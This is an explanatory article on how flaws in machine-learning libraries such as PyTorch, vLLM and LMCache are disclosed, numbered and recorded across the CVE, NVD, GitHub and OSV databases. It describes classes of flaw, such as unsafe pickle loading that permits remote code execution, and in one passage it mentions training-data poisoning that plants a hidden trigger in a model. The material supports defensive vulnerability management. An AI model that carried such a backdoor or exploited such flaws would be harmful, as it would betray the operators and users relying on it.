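# Vulnerabilities in machine-learning software libraries as recorded in the CVE and OSV databases

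## Machine-learning libraries and the databases that record their flaws

Developers use machine-learning libraries to build, train, run and track machine-learning models. Well-known examples include PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM, llama.cpp and LangChain. Like other software, these libraries contain mistakes, some of which let an attacker steal data, crash a service or take over a computer. When such a mistake becomes public, it often receives an identifier and an entry in one or more public databases. The oldest of these, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, dates from 1999. A newer group of databases shares a format called Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) for recording exactly which versions of a package each flaw affects.

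### The layers of software

Most AI products are built on a numerical framework such as PyTorch, a Python package that does arithmetic on tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions) and can run it on graphics processors (GPUs). Users write Python, but most of the arithmetic runs in compiled C++ and GPU code. This code is far faster than Python but lacks many of the checks that stop a Python program from reading or writing memory not allocated to it.

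Training a model produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, which developers save to a file. A model-file loader turns that file back into a working model. llama.cpp, a C and C++ program for running language models on ordinary computers, has a loader for its own file format, and PyTorch has the function `torch.load` for files that PyTorch saves. People often download model files from strangers, so loaders often handle unchecked input.

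An inference server keeps a model in memory and answers requests over a network, often from many users at once. vLLM does this for language models. Application and agent frameworks such as LangChain connect a language model to documents, databases and other tools. In an agent, the model's output determines the next action, so that output can be run as a database query or a system command. MLflow, an experiment tracker, stores the settings, results and saved models of each training run and displays them in a browser, so it has the usual security problems of a web application.

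One deployment can contain most of these layers. A LangChain agent may send its requests to a vLLM server, which runs on PyTorch, so a flaw in PyTorch can affect someone who never chose to install it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the flaw still has only one CVE identifier, which covers every product that shares the vulnerable code. A project that updates a flawed dependency does not get a new one.

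### Bugs, vulnerabilities, advisories and patches

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. Most bugs are unrelated to security. GitHub defines a vulnerability, for its own database, as a problem in code that somebody could exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. These harms are, respectively, leaked secrets, unauthorised changes to data or behaviour, and software that stops working.

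The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. The CVE Program tells the organisations that assign its identifiers to treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, even if the developers chose it on purpose, and to leave out conditions that have no effect on security.

An advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability in a named package. It usually gives the range of versions that contain the flaw and the first version that fixes it. A patch is the code change that removes the flaw, and most users receive it by installing a newer release. An advisory can come out before a patch, since the CVE rules call for an identifier whether or not a fix is available.

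GitHub distinguishes vulnerabilities from malware, a term it uses only for code designed to do harm. Its malware notices list no fixed version because no version is safe, so the only remedy is to stop using the package.

### Flaws in the library and weaknesses of the model

A flaw in a machine-learning library is different from a weakness in a model. If someone alters a photograph of a stop sign too slightly for a person to notice, an image classifier may label it a speed-limit sign. In a car, that error could kill someone, but the library underneath the classifier has done its calculations correctly. A new release of the library would not reliably correct the label, because the weakness lies in what the model learned. By contrast, when a loader runs hidden commands as it opens a file, the fault is in particular lines of code and particular versions, and one patch removes it for every model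 the loader opens.

The databases are much better suited to recording the flaw in the loader, because their records are built around a product, its affected versions and, if there is one, a fixed version. The CVE list was already sixteen years old when Google released TensorFlow, and its designers had operating systems and servers in mind.

People in the field disagree about whether models should also receive CVE identifiers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against it. NVIDIA's security staff divide the proposals they see into flaws in the software around a model, supply-chain tampering (such as altered weights), and statistical behaviour such as memorised training data or the stop-sign error. They then ask two questions. The first is whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property. The second is whether the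 problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help someone find and fix it. For nearly every known attack, they answer no to both. They compare these attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into text that an application passes on unchecked. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application.

The argument about fixes is stronger than the argument about design. A C program with a memory error also does exactly what its programmers wrote, but that doesn't excuse the error. NVIDIA also summarises the CVE definition of a vulnerability more narrowly than the CVE Program words it. The official definition includes behaviour that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which could cover at least some model behaviour. NVIDIA publishes models too, so it has a stake in where the reports go. It does accept one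 exception. If an attacker poisons the training data so that a model misbehaves whenever a hidden trigger appears, the result is a distinct weight file that people could usefully track under a CVE number.

The CVE Program's rules forbid a numbering organisation to accept or refuse a case solely because the technology is artificial intelligence or machine learning. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the programme's AI working group found that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. OpenAI assigns identifiers for flaws in its own products, and its policy covers technical security vulnerabilities that could compromise its systems, its data or the software it distributes (OpenAI, 2025).

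The stop-sign error does fit into a different catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which is a numbered list of types of software flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains the list. In April 2026 it added a group of four types called *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, one of which covers recognition systems that handle deliberately altered inputs badly. These types describe kinds of flaw and do not record flaws in particular products. MITRE notes on the same page that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

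### Who runs the databases

Six public collections matter for these libraries, and most of them copy from one another.

Much of the data in the other databases comes from the CVE list. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed the list in a January 1999 paper, and it opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. MITRE still runs the programme. Its sole sponsor is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. The records come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. CNAs include software makers, open-source projects, bug bounty firms and national response teams.

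A CVE record can consist of just an identifier, a description and one public reference. Its main purpose is to let people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable cautioned that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether a given organisation should deal with it first.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is the US government's expanded copy of the CVE list, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *General Information* (2022) traces it to 1999, when it was called ICAT, while the CVE Program's *CVE and NVD Relationship* gives 2005 as the year NIST launched it. NIST's staff enrich CVE records by adding a severity score, a type of weakness and a machine-readable statement of the affected products. They base these additions on the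 description, the references and other public information, and do not test the software. NIST aimed to enrich every record until April 2026, when it limited enrichment to records that meet certain criteria.

GitHub, which hosts the code for most of these libraries, started its own database in November 2019. GitHub (2019) described it as a collection of vulnerabilities matched to the packages whose use the site already tracked. Each identifier consists of the letters GHSA and three groups of four random characters. GitHub's curators take entries from advisories that projects publish on the site, from the NVD and from several databases for individual programming languages, and check each entry's validity and package name.

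GitHub also automatically imports unreviewed entries from the NVD into its database. Its staff do not check these for accuracy or completeness, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning developers about flawed dependencies, sends no alerts for them.

A more specialised collection covers packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which Python developers install packages. PyTorch, vLLM, LangChain and MLflow are all distributed there, so the collection is relevant to most of the software above. In May 2021, Ingram (2021), in *Create pypa/advisory-db*, put its creation to a vote within the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), the group that maintains Python's packaging tools. The identifiers begin with PYSEC. Anyone may propose a new entry or a correction, but much of the content comes from the NVD. Software guesses which Python package and versions a CVE record refers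 to, with what PyPA calls "a small amount of human triage".

OSV is the name of both a format and a service. Google introduced the project in *Launching OSV* (February 2021), with an initial set of flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs malformed input to expose faults. In June, Google published a common format and brought in the databases for Go, Rust and Python. Its engineers explained that software could not easily match the product names in CVE records to the names and version numbers that package managers use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, now maintains the format, according to its *OSV Schema*, and GitHub and PyPA publish in it. OSV held 44,000 advisories by May 2023, according to Chang and Catlin's *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* (2023).

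The OSV.dev service collects advisories from all these databases and lets anyone query them by package version or by commit (a single saved change to source code). The records originate in the source databases, and OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs anyone who finds an error to the database that supplied the entry. The service adds some information of its own, chiefly lists of the individual versions affected and links between entries that describe the same flaw.

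CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is much narrower than the other five. CISA (2021) announced it on 3 November 2021 along with a directive that sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to deal with the listed flaws. Under *BOD 22-01*, CISA needs reliable evidence that an attacker is actively exploiting a flaw against public or private organisations before adding it. The catalogue has no numbering scheme of its own and, like the NVD, uses CVE identifiers.

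### One flaw under several identifiers

A PyTorch flaw disclosed in April 2025 appears in several of these databases. The function `torch.load` has a setting, `weights_only=True`, which PyTorch's documentation presented as the safe way to open a model file. Ji'an Zhou discovered that even with this setting, a file could lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the machine that loads the file. Versions 2.5.1 and earlier contain the flaw, and version 2.6.0 fixes it.

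OSV.dev has three entries for this flaw. OSV generated the first, *PyTorch* (2025), from the CVE list. The second is GitHub's advisory, also titled *PyTorch* (2025), and the third is OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), from the Python database.

| Identifier | Home database | Publication time on 18 April 2025 (UTC) | How the entry identifies the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6 | GitHub Advisory Database | 15:19 | PyPI package `torch` |
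| CVE-2025-32434 | CVE list | 15:48 | PyTorch's source-code repository |
| PYSEC-2025-41 | Python packaging advisory database | 16:15 | PyPI package `torch` |

Each entry's "aliases" field lists the identifiers of the other two, so a developer who finds one entry can find the rest. The field also lists a fourth identifier, BIT-pytorch-2025-32434, from Bitnami, a publisher of ready-to-run software packages. Anyone who totaled the entries across all these databases without merging aliases would count Zhou's discovery four times.

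*Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025) reserves the word "alias" for records that differ functionally only in their identifiers. The PyTorch entries do not quite fit this definition. GitHub's entry contains Zhou's own account of the problem, the CVE entry has a short summary instead, and the Python entry uses an older version of the severity scale. But they all concern the same fault in the same code, with the same remedy.

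A Linux distribution's notice about the flaw would be a different case, because distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu often patch the older version they already ship, so the affected versions and the fix are no longer the same. Lowe and Gong describe a separate field, "upstream", that links a distribution's notice to the original CVE record. Another field, "related", links different flaws that share a cause or an effect.

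Agreement among aliases is weaker evidence of accuracy when one entry may have been copied from another. The description in the Python entry matches the one in the CVE entry word for word, and its publication time matches the NVD's to the second, which suggests that PyPA's software copied it from the NVD feed. Any mistake in the CVE description would probably have appeared in the Python database too.

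## How a reported flaw becomes an advisory

The three PyTorch entries of April 2025 appeared within an hour of one another, but publication is a late step in handling a flaw. By then, someone has usually reported the flaw privately, the maintainers have confirmed it and written a fix, and a CNA has assigned an identifier. After publication, other databases copy the record, and some of the package's users get an alert. Some flaws don't follow this order. In October 2026, a critical flaw in LMCache, a program that speeds up language-model servers such as vLLM, became public before anyone could install a fix.

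### Private report and confirmation

People who find a flaw normally report it privately so that the maintainers can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. On GitHub, maintainers can do this work in a repository advisory, a notice attached to the project's code page. They open a draft that the public cannot see, discuss the problem there, write the fix in a temporary private copy of the code, and publish the advisory when they are ready (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*).

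huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software, is another private channel. The finder submits a report to the platform, which brings in the project's maintainers, and a valid report can earn the finder a payment. These payments also influence which projects researchers examine, and so how many advisories each project has.

Other finders go through a coordinator. A researcher at Orca Security found several flaws in SGLang, which serves language models like vLLM does, and reported them through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US group that mediates between finders and software makers. Christopher Cullen, a CERT/CC researcher, contributed further analysis. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, handled a flaw in LangGraph, the agent framework from the makers of LangChain. Its advisory, *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache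 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), came out on 3 March, after LangChain had issued an update.

Someone has to reproduce each reported problem and decide whether it is a vulnerability. In open-source projects this often falls to a few people, and AI tools have added to their work. Valkey, a database in which LMCache can store its data, published five advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026), written by three Valkey developers, says that three people independently reported the same bug within two weeks. It also quotes Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerabilities for the cloud project OpenStack, on a "seemingly unending deluge of reports" from people who search code with language models. Valkey has responded partly by issuing CVE identifiers for a narrower set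 of bugs, so a change in a project's yearly CVE count can reflect a change of policy.

AI-assisted searches find real flaws. Lutra Security's *Potential insecure deserialization in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) reproduces a CVE record that credits the discovery to Ben Morris "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research".

### Who assigns the identifier

No single CNA covers machine-learning libraries. The choice depends on who owns the software and on how the report came in.

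GitHub is a CNA, and a project that keeps its code there can request an identifier while its advisory is still a draft. GitHub has assigned identifiers for flaws in TensorFlow, PyTorch, vLLM and llama.cpp. huntr has also acted as a CNA and assigned many of MLflow's identifiers. Companies often assign identifiers to flaws in software they own. Lutra Security's *Disk Cache Deserialization Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records that IBM did so for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications from ready-made components. A CNA can also be a company with no part in the project, such as VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database that assigned an identifier to an LMCache flaw in June 2026.

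A CNA can reserve an identifier before it publishes the record. IBM reserved the Langflow identifier, CVE-2026-8476, on 13 May 2026 and published the record on 17 July, 65 days later. JFrog, a software company with a security research team, published its record of the flaw in Artifactory, its own product for storing software packages, twelve days after reserving the identifier. VulDB published its LMCache record after about nine hours. These intervals are only a rough guide to how long each flaw stayed private, because finders may have reported the flaws well before the CNA reserved an identifier, and CNAs can reserve identifiers in advance.

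### How many identifiers a group of bugs receives

One report can describe several bugs, and the CVE rules count them according to whether developers could fix them separately. MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older version, made "independently fixable" the first test for a report, and version 4.0 kept the idea. In *The CVE program's new rules*, the code-scanning company Semgrep objected that the definition is too vague to use in practice. The objection is reasonable, since programmers can easily disagree on whether two similar mistakes in neighbouring functions need one fix or two.

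The SGLang report, for example, led to three identifiers. CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 concern two separate features that rebuild Python objects from network messages without checking who sent them. CVE-2026-3989 concerns a script that opens a saved file in the same unsafe format. According to CERT/CC, version 0.5.10 fixes all three. Flaws are therefore independently fixable if they can be repaired separately, even if developers ship the repairs together.

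Version 4.0 also has rules for flaws that involve more than one product. A CNA that is unsure whether two products share the vulnerable code should give them different identifiers. When products become vulnerable by using another product's functions, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions. Otherwise, a single identifier covers them all.

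This last rule matters greatly for machine-learning software because many of its flaws involve pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. A program can use pickle safely if it loads only files it wrote itself, so the rule would place responsibility on each program that loads files from untrusted sources. In practice, SGLang, Langflow and LMCache have each received their own identifiers for broadly the same mistake. CERT/CC recommends that projects avoid pickle functions altogether because of their inherent risks, but even if every project agreed, Python would not receive a single identifier to replace the separate ones.

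The CVE Program has revised its rules since then. Version 4.2.0 has applied since 25 August 2026.

### From the CVE list to the other databases

Copying a record from one database to another can take hours or weeks. In June, VulDB assigned CVE-2026-10813 to a low-severity weakness in how LMCache labels cached data. VulDB published it when the maintainers had not yet accepted the proposed fix.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Step |
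|---|---|
| 4 June, 05:34 | VulDB reserves the identifier |
| 4 June, 14:45 | VulDB publishes the CVE record |
| 4 June, 16:16 | The NVD lists the record |
| 4 June, 18:30 | GitHub imports it as an unreviewed entry |
| 23 July, 11:41 | The Python database publishes its own entry |

These times come from several copies of the record. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) gives the reservation time, and OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) gives the publication time. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, reproduces GitHub's entry in *GHSA-3hh9-752g-5g22* (2026), which also gives the time of the NVD listing.

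The record reached GitHub in less than four hours, but the imported entry did not name an affected package. Software that checks a developer's list of installed packages needs that name. The Python database supplied it 49 days after the CVE record appeared, in an entry that OSV.dev then collected (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3480*, 2026). Until then, a Python developer could have found the flaw by searching for LMCache, but an automatic check would probably have missed it unless GitHub had reviewed its entry in the meantime.

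Records also change after publication. In June the CVE description listed versions up to 0.4.6 as affected. By 28 October, OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* listed versions up to 0.5.4 as affected and included a code change that fixes the flaw. The project had probably kept releasing versions without the fix. A developer who read the original record in June and upgraded to 0.5.0 would have had no reason to suspect the flaw was still there.

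### Two routes through GitHub's review

Dependabot, GitHub's alerting tool, ignores advisories that GitHub hasn't reviewed, so GitHub's review strongly affects who hears about a flaw. Segal and colleagues collected all 288,604 advisories in GitHub's database as of 21 August 2025 and found that GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of them, or 8.2%.

That share does not measure a backlog, because GitHub imports CVE records for every kind of software, including phones, routers and office programs, but reviews only those that affect packages in the registries it supports. Some unreviewed entries are awaiting review, and others do not describe a valid vulnerability. The supported registries serve languages such as Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Rust. The study has no category for C or C++, so a flaw in llama.cpp can easily remain unreviewed however well its maintainers document it.

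Python packages account for 3,872 of the reviewed advisories, fewer than Java, PHP or JavaScript packages do. GitHub's database lists 497 of the Python advisories as critical and 1,490 as high severity. Maintainers started 1,378 of the Python advisories (36%) as repository advisories, compared with 26% across all languages. Another 2,465 (64%) came from the NVD, and the remaining 29 came from elsewhere. Segal and colleagues do not separate machine-learning packages from other Python packages, so these figures may not hold for machine-learning libraries.

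One of the two main routes is much faster than the other. For advisories published after June 2022, Segal and colleagues measured the time from the first patched release to GitHub's review.

| Route | 25% reviewed within | 50% within | 75% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begun by the maintainers | 0.5 days | 2.0 days | 12.2 days | 79 days |
| Through the NVD | 7.1 days | 27.7 days | 127.2 days | 673 days |

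GitHub's reviewers add little to the typical delay. Once an advisory is public on GitHub, the median wait for a review is 0.45 days on the maintainers' route and 0.84 days on the NVD route. Most of the 28 days must therefore pass before GitHub has anything to review. However, one in twenty of the NVD advisories waited more than 146 days for review.

Maintainers who draft their own advisory control its timing, because they also write the fix and can release the two together. They also know the package's name and which versions contain the flaw. On the NVD route, a project may release a patch without any notice, and an outsider may request an identifier weeks later. The CVE record then has to reach the NVD, GitHub has to import it, and a curator has to work out which package it concerns. Segal and colleagues attribute the gap between the two routes to these differences, not to any policy of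 reviewing maintainers' advisories first. GitHub's own part in the delay became much smaller after June 2022, when GitHub finished loading older NVD records into its database and automatic imports were running steadily.

Segal and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of the process. Advisories arrive at an average rate of λ per day and join a single queue, which GitHub works through at a rate of μ₁ per day. A fraction *p* of them first spend an extra period reaching the NVD, with an average length of 1/μ₂ days. The average time from patch to review is then

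T = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + p/μ₂.

The fitted values are λ = 3.413, μ₁ = 3.433, μ₂ = 0.006 and *p* = 0.474. The queue contributes about 50 days to the average and the NVD detour about 79, for a total of 129. If only a tenth of advisories took the detour, the average would fall to 67 days.

This estimate is useful mainly as a sign that the route matters. The averages are far above the medians because a few advisories waited for years, a pattern the model does not reproduce. In the model, a queue with an average wait of 50 days has a median wait of about 35 days, but half of the maintainers' own advisories got through within two days. The forecast also assumes that a project that changed routes would become as quick as those already using repository advisories, but those projects may simply be better organised. Among the repositories for which Segal and colleagues had a score, 69% of those linked to a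 repository advisory had a written security policy, compared with 40% of the others.

Between patch and review, the fix is public but many users do not know they need it. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The makers of LiteLLM, a library that gives programs one interface to many language models, argue that AI agents have made this much faster. In October 2026 they announced a private registry that will provide fixes for the library's most severe flaws before the fixes are released publicly (LiteLLM, 2026). Registry users will gain time to upgrade. Everyone else will run the flawed version for longer than if the fix were released to everyone at the same time, and will be worse off if the flaw leaks or an attacker finds it independently.

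### NIST's change of April 2026

Almost two thirds of GitHub's reviewed Python advisories came from the NVD, so a change to the NVD can affect machine-learning packages even if their developers never consult it. On 15 April 2026 NIST, which runs the NVD, stopped trying to enrich every CVE record.

NIST was receiving more CVE records than its staff could process. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024.

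NIST now gives priority to the flaws it thinks could do the most widespread damage. Flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue keep the priority they have always had. The new procedure also relies on a published definition of critical software. All other records still enter the NVD, but NIST labels them "Lowest Priority" and does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. It concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record.

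NIST also moved its backlog of unenriched records, those with an NVD publication date before 1 March 2026, into a "Not Scheduled" category. It may enrich them as resources allow. The backlog contained no KEV flaws, because NIST had already dealt with them.

NIST used to calculate its own severity score for every record, even when the CNA had supplied one. It no longer does this routinely, so many records have only the CNA's score. This avoids some duplicated work but removes a second opinion on scores from companies that may have an interest in the result. A vendor may prefer a low score for its own product, and a security firm gets more attention for a critical discovery than for a minor one. When an enriched record later changes, NIST reanalyzes it only if it knows that the change materially affects the information it added.

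For a typical machine-learning library, the outcome depends on how much information the CNA provides. The NVD listed the June flaw in LMCache as "Deferred", meaning that NIST had put off its enrichment. VulDB had already given the flaw a severity score of 3.6 out of 10 and a weakness type, and the Python database later linked it to the right package, so a record can become usable without NIST's help. But when a CNA supplies only a description and a link, the volunteers and curators at the other databases have to do work that NIST might once have done. Segal and colleagues' data end eight months before the change, so their median of 28 days may no longer hold for the NVD route.

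### The LMCache flaw of October 2026

The second LMCache flaw, CVE-2026-105192, was far more serious. LMCache stores intermediate results from a language model so that servers do not have to calculate them again. It can run inside a vLLM process or as a separate server that several machines share. The separate server accepted messages without a login and used pickle to unpack some of them, so anyone able to connect could run commands on the machine.

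Yuval Moravchick of JFrog found the flaw in LMCache, and JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026 with a severity score of 9.8. The Hacker News reported that day in *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) that the flaw affected every version from 0.3.9, released a year earlier, to 0.5.5, the latest stable version, as well as the test versions of 0.5.6. LMCache had not released a fix or published an advisory.

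Operators could still protect themselves by following JFrog's advice to keep the server closed to other machines or confine it to a trusted network. The server accepts connections only from its own machine by default, and the score of 9.8 applies to servers opened to other machines. However, LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, used the open setting, so some people who followed it were probably exposed without realizing it.

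The best argument for publishing before a fix existed is that, because this protection was available, an operator who read JFrog's notice could act on it the same day. But attackers could read the notice too, and many operators do not follow security companies' announcements. For them, the project's own advisory or an automatic alert matters more.

On 6 October, the day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user posted six other security reports about LMCache in the project's public issue tracker. When The Hacker News wrote about them, the maintainers had not confirmed them and none had a CVE identifier. Because the user posted the reports publicly, the maintainers had no chance to check them in private first.

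LMCache announced that version 0.5.6 fixes JFrog's flaw, CVE-2026-105192. The release must date from between 7 and 16 October. GitHub published its advisory, GHSA-w5f2-9q9c-ff4h, on 16 October at 20:08 UTC. OffSeq, a security company that gathers such notices, added it to its collection three hours later. The copy in OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.3.9 and later, up to but not including 0.5.6.

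Nine days therefore passed between the disclosure and a GitHub advisory that named a version to install. This is shorter than the 28-day median for the NVD route, but the two periods start at different points. LMCache's users were at known risk before a patch existed, while Segal and colleagues start counting when a patch is released. They also excluded 453 advisories that GitHub had reviewed before the patch's release date, so their medians leave out cases in which users received a reviewed warning and then had to wait for a fix.

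Version 0.5.6 also added support for more hardware and for SGLang, and changed two administrative default settings. An operator with a large installation might want to test these changes before upgrading, even with a critical flaw unpatched. By 12 November, LMCache had reached version 0.5.7.post1, which is outside the affected range.

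## How an advisory states versions, type of flaw and severity

An advisory such as the one for the October LMCache flaw gives an exact range of affected versions, so software can check the packages on a machine against it and warn an operator who doesn't read security notices. Advisories also give the type of flaw and a severity score in standard forms, so programs can sort and filter advisories by either. Choosing a type or a score takes more judgement than listing versions, and competent analysts can disagree about either.

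### The fields of an OSV record

An OSV record is a file in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2023) defines version 1.4.0 of the record format. Later versions in the same series may add fields but may not change what existing ones mean, so older software can still read newer records. Chainguard's *CGA-854q-59xp-3wpm* (2026), a record of a vLLM flaw, uses version 1.7.5. It has an "upstream" field and a score from version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), neither of which existed in version 1.4.0.

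OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) is the Python database's record of another vLLM flaw, in which the server loaded data from users without checking it properly. The `id` field holds the record's identifier, and `aliases` lists the flaw's other identifiers, CVE-2025-62164 and GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf. The `published` and `modified` fields hold times in UTC. If two copies of a record differ, the one with the later `modified` time is authoritative. A `withdrawn` time means the database has retracted the record.

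The `published` time is a poor guide to a flaw's age. The Python database published its record of one flaw on 7 July 2026, but OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), GitHub's record of the same flaw, dates from 20 November 2025, 229 days earlier.

People read the next few fields more than programs do. `summary` is a one-line description and `details` a longer one. `references` holds links, each with a type such as "advisory" or "fix", and `credits` can list the people who found the flaw. `severity` contains a CVSS vector, a string of abbreviations from which anyone can recalculate the score.

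Automatic checks rely mainly on the `affected` field. Each entry in it identifies a package by its name and its ecosystem, usually a package registry. Both are necessary because `zlib` on PyPI and `zlib` on npm, the JavaScript registry, are different pieces of software. The entry then lists individual versions, ranges of versions, or both.

Version 1.4.0 of the OSV schema has no standard field for the type of flaw. GitHub puts its CWE labels in `database_specific`, a field whose contents each database defines. In OSV's *GHSA-w2r7-9579-27hf* (2024), for instance, that field contains the label CWE-617 and the time of GitHub's review. Anyone combining records from several databases therefore has to find out where each one keeps its labels, if it has any.

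### Matching an installed version

A range consists of events. An `introduced` event marks the first version with the flaw, and a `fixed` event marks the first version without it. Chang and Cox give a procedure for deciding whether an installed version is affected:

1. Find the entries in `affected` for the installed package.
2. If an entry lists the exact installed version, report it as affected.
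3. Otherwise, sort the events in each range from the earliest version to the latest, and start from "not affected".
4. Go through the events in order. Switch to "affected" at each `introduced` version that the installed version equals or exceeds, and back to "not affected" at each `fixed` version that it equals or exceeds.
5. Report the installed version as affected if the result for any range is "affected".

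The switching lets one range cover several release lines. Suppose a flaw entered a package in version 1.0 and developers fixed it in 1.4 and, separately, in 2.1. The range would list four events: introduced 1.0, fixed 1.4, introduced 2.0, fixed 2.1. Version 1.5 comes after the first two events, so it is unaffected. Version 2.0.3 also comes after the third, so it is affected.

If no fixed version is known, a database can use `last_affected` instead, which marks every later release as unaffected. If the developers keep releasing versions without a fix, as LMCache's probably did after June, the record becomes wrong unless someone updates it. Chang and Cox strongly recommend `fixed` where possible. Another event, `limit`, sets an upper bound on the whole range, and without it the range has none.

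Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reported that CVE-2026-116177 affects vLLM from 0.10.2 through the 0.24 releases. This is a simple range with two events, introduced 0.10.2 and fixed 0.25.0. The fault is in the code that prepares images for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that accept images and text. That code changes a limit on image size for the whole program, and an attacker without a login can use up the server's memory.

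| Installed version | At or after 0.10.2? | At or after 0.25.0? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.2 | No | No | Not affected |
| 0.24.0 | Yes | No | Affected |
| 0.25.0rc1 | Yes | No | Affected |
| 0.25.0 | Yes | Yes | Not affected |

A program that compared versions as plain text would make mistakes. Version 0.2.0, for example, is older than 0.10.2 and so outside the range, but as text "0.2.0" sorts between "0.10.2" and "0.25.0", so the program would report it as affected. The OSV format avoids this by giving each range a type, which determines how versions are ordered. One type uses Semantic Versioning, a widely used numbering convention. Another uses the ecosystem's own rules and is the usual choice for Python packages. A third uses commits, which a program can evaluate only with a copy of the project's code history.

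The suffix "rc1" marks a release candidate, a test build that precedes the final release. Python's rules place 0.25.0rc1 before 0.25.0, so the OSV procedure counts it as affected even if it already contains the fix. A scanner that translated the OSV range into Python's syntax for version requirements would not flag this build, because "<0.25.0" excludes release candidates of 0.25.0 in that syntax. For an operator, a false alarm is better than a missed vulnerability, since installing the final release clears the alarm.

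The same ordering can leave a vulnerable version out at the lower end of a range. If 0.10.2rc1 already contained the flawed code, the range for CVE-2026-116177 would wrongly exclude it. GitHub's record of a different vLLM flaw, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), avoids this by starting the range at a release candidate, 0.20.2rc0.

Ferris was wrong to write on 26 October that vLLM had patched CVE-2026-116177 "this week". GitHub's record, published on 13 August, already listed 0.26.0 as the version that fixed the other flaw, so version 0.25.0 must have been available for months. Anyone who had kept vLLM up to date over the summer was outside the affected range before CVE-2026-116177 became public.

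### Product names in the NVD

The NVD identifies software by Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme that covers hardware, operating systems and applications. In NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), which concerns another vLLM flaw, NIST's staff entered this name:

`cpe:2.3:a:vllm:vllm:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

In this name, 2.3 is the version of the naming scheme, and "a" stands for application. The vendor and the product follow, both "vllm". The eight asterisks mean that the version and other details, such as language and target hardware, are unspecified. A separate entry gives the version range, from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0. NIST added all this on 26 June 2026, six days after the record arrived, although it had ended routine enrichment in April.

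The NVD's version range works much like a pair of OSV events, but the CPE name does not specify a registry or a package. Google's engineers pointed to this mismatch when they published the OSV format. Guessing the package from a similar name can miss a flawed package or flag an unrelated one with the same name.

CPE is more useful for products that contain a library but have a different name. The record of CVE-2026-56340 also lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server as affected and two other Red Hat AI products as unaffected. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) names the packages inside Red Hat's products that contain vLLM. Its version entries are build numbers such as 1782352847, which a customer cannot compare with vLLM's release numbers. Customers who bought the Red Hat product need Red Hat's entry rather than the OSV record, which is for people who installed vLLM from PyPI.

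### Labels for the type of flaw

A CWE label classifies the mistake behind a flaw. CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data, applies when a program rebuilds objects from bytes that an attacker may have written, as SGLang and LMCache did with pickle. CWE-94, code injection, applies when outside input becomes part of code that the program generates and runs. CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, applies when a program writes outside the memory set aside for its data. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives CWE-787 as the label for a flaw in llama.cpp. The developers of llama.cpp number their builds, and the affected range runs from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658.

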